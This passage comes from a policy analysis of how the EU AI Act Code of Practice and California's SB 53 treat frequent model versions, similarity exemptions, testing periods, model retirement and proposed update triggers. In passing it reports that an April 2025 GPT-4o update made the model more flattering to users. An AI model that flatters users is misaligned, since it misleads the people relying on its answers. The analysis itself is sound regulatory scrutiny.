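- The model is similarly safe to one that the developer has already assessed.

The one-month exemption is a rare written rule on when a new model makes work on the old one unnecessary. It is reasonable if most users are about to switch to the new model. But it applies even if the old model will stay on sale for another year, and the Code has no rule for what happens if the new model is delayed. The developer decides for itself whether the exemption applies, whereas a drug company needs a written release from the FDA. The developer must keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office, but the public may never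 see it.

### Relying on a similar model

The Code permits carry-over, one risk at a time. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under these conditions:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
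3. The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model meets the conditions for every risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates too.

This is stricter than Google's continuity assumption for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the developer has to run at least some benchmarks on the new version.

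The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment. On a strict reading, this rule stops a developer from comparing each version only with the previous one while small gains add up. But a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. GPT-4o could qualify, although OpenAI never named the snapshot it had tested.

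If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Google and Anthropic replaced most of their 2026 Flash and Opus models within about ten weeks, so a developer could easily replace its model before the skipped tests were due.

### Twenty business days for testing

Developers that sign the Code must give testers enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, for both internal and outside teams, but does not make it a fixed minimum. The testing period must fall before release because the full assessment has to be finished by then.

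Among the cases that miclchen collected, METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR got access on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, but its evaluation took less time than that, and it is unclear whether the access continued until release day. A much shorter period of access, like the one the UK AI Security Institute had for Claude Opus 4.6, would not by itself breach the Code, because another outside evaluator could have had longer.

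A developer can release a version every three weeks and still test each one for four weeks. Some tests would overlap, with an average of about 1.3 versions (28 ÷ 21) in testing at a time. The developer would also have to finish each version four weeks before release, which is probably harder for a company racing its rivals to accept than the overlap.

Developers can go without outside evaluators if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

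After release, developers must give some independent researchers free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe to a reference model. A developer can delay publication of these researchers' findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. Thirty business days is six weeks, about twice as long as Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash was the newest model in its line.

### What happens when a developer withdraws a model

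Under the Code, a developer can stop monitoring a model after taking it off the market. The developer must still keep the documentation for at least ten years after release and file a final report on any serious incident within 60 days of resolving it. It must also protect the weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is already free to download.

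A developer that withdraws a model apparently must still submit any overdue initial report, because nothing in the Code cancels that requirement. The six-monthly updates end when the model is withdrawn, because they apply only to models on the market.

These rules fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. A developer that deletes its download page has arguably retired the model and can stop monitoring it, though other people may run their copies for years.

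### The 2027 deadline for older models

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The EU has since amended the Act, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they delayed many duties for "high-risk" systems, a separate category, until December 2027. But Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement* notes that the deal behind the changes did not alter the core duties for general-purpose models, so the August 2027 deadline seems to stand.

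Many of the older models will be gone by then. The table covers five well-known ones.

| Model | First released | In early December 2026 | On 2 August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Retired by Anthropic and no longer listed by Amazon | Gone |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | Retired, but open to paying chat users | Unclear |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Two dated snapshots left for developers | Shut down |
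| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Weights in circulation | Weights in circulation |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Weights in circulation | Weights in circulation |

Four of the five are still available in some form, but only the two open-weight models are almost certain to be available at the deadline. A full count would include many other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The Act's safety-testing duties may not cover all five, since some probably fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

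OpenAI plans to shut down the last GPT-4o snapshots 200 days before the deadline. It could then have offered GPT-4o for 32 months without ever being required to give the AI Office a safety report on it. The deadline matters more for Llama 3.1, which people will probably still be using then.

The Commission's broad definition of a model could also extend the grace period to newer versions. The Commission applies the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout its life, so a version released in 2026 but built on a pre-training run from before August 2025 seems to get the same extra time.

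GPT-5 came out five days too late to qualify for the extra time the Act gives older models, unless OpenAI built it on one of them. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that OpenAI gave only a very brief description of GPT-5's training data instead of the detailed public summary the Act requires. The Commission could not impose fines for another year, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 several times.

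### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The report and summaries can be part of a model card or system card.

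The law requires developers to disclose and justify a substantial modification only when they deploy the modified version. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the duty more broadly, as covering any "substantial modification". The law gives no measure of "substantially", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Each company therefore writes its own rule, and outsiders can read it and argue about whether the company followed it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

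There seems to have been no public dispute over this phrase so far. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without safety results after the law took effect, would be a good test case. Critics could argue that the extra computation made it a substantially modified version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI would probably have the stronger case, because the law applies to models and the Pro setting does not change the weights.

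SB 53 sets no minimum testing time. A developer whose framework requires little testing would have little to summarise.

### Three difficult situations

| Situation | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A minor version every three weeks | New assessment if the change materially undermines the last one | New report if the version is substantially modified |
| An unannounced change under the same name | Same duty, but the public may not see the update | Same duty, judged by the developer's own criteria |
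| A model retired before its report is due | Initial report apparently still owed; older models may escape | Rarely arises, because the report is due at release |

The Code may have a loophole for developers that release minor versions often. Suppose a developer files a report in January and then releases a slightly more capable model every three weeks. No single change is big enough to require an update. By July the changes may add up to a large one, which the six-monthly update should cover because changes are measured against the last report. But the developer could claim the one-month exemption every time, because its next, more capable model is always less than a month away. The AI Office could reasonably object, since the Code is meant to be read in light of its purpose. If the next release counts as a new model, it also needs its own report.

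Whether an unannounced change requires an updated model report under the Code depends on what the change affects. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, involved further training, one of the Code's examples of a change that can require an updated report. But the Code names only four risks that every developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could have concluded that flattery did not amount to harmful manipulation and that the report did not need updating.

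Regulators can also struggle with unannounced changes. In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors. The Commission opened proceedings under a different law, the Digital Services Act. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which was meant to fix the problem. A regulator can act against a company without knowing the version, but will find it harder to confirm that the fix worked.

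SB 53 deals best with the early retirement of models, because a developer that must publish its report by release day cannot postpone it until the model has been retired.

### Three triggers instead of "material change"

Abraham and Bucknall, who scored nine companies on what they disclose about updates, argue that terms such as "material change" are too vague. They also note that the Commission's one-third threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning, although a company can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

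| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set limit | Updated documentation |
| Changed component | A new system prompt, safety filter, tool or computation budget | Logged disclosure within a fixed period |

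These would have covered several past cases. OpenAI would have had to disclose its 27 April 2025 edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, and the update that had made the model flatter users would probably have counted as drift. OpenAI would also have had to disclose the Pro setting, because it changes the computation budget. A large enough jump in the Pro version's biology scores would have required a full re-evaluation.

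As with behavioural fingerprinting, the main weakness is that a developer that knows the test prompts can tune its model to them. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a developer could work out a tester's methods from its request logs.

The component trigger depends on whether the developer changed a component, not on how the model scores, so a developer can't avoid it by tuning the model. But outsiders usually can't see a system prompt or safety filter, so the trigger relies on developers to report changes honestly. It could also produce many trivial disclosures, because companies adjust these components often.

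The thresholds are still undecided. Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations and expect companies to resist firm numbers, which would raise costs and expose them to more audits. Whether a new test is triggered also depends on the baseline. With a five-point threshold, three successive two-point gains would not trigger a test if the developer compared each version with the one before, but the third gain would trigger one if the developer compared each version with the last one it had fully tested. The proposal applies mainly to hosted models.

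### Duties on the company

A duty that applies to the company does not depend on which version is current. Anthropic's periodic risk reports work this way, and the Code similarly requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and record any failure to follow them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of companies also signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors.

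Releasing a new model does not postpone either date. An auditor with access to internal records could also check what happened to each test a company had promised, which nobody outside the company can do now. But the December deadline is for hiring an auditor, which does not guarantee that anyone will examine a particular model. And because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline faces no fine under it, unlike a developer that breaches the AI Act.
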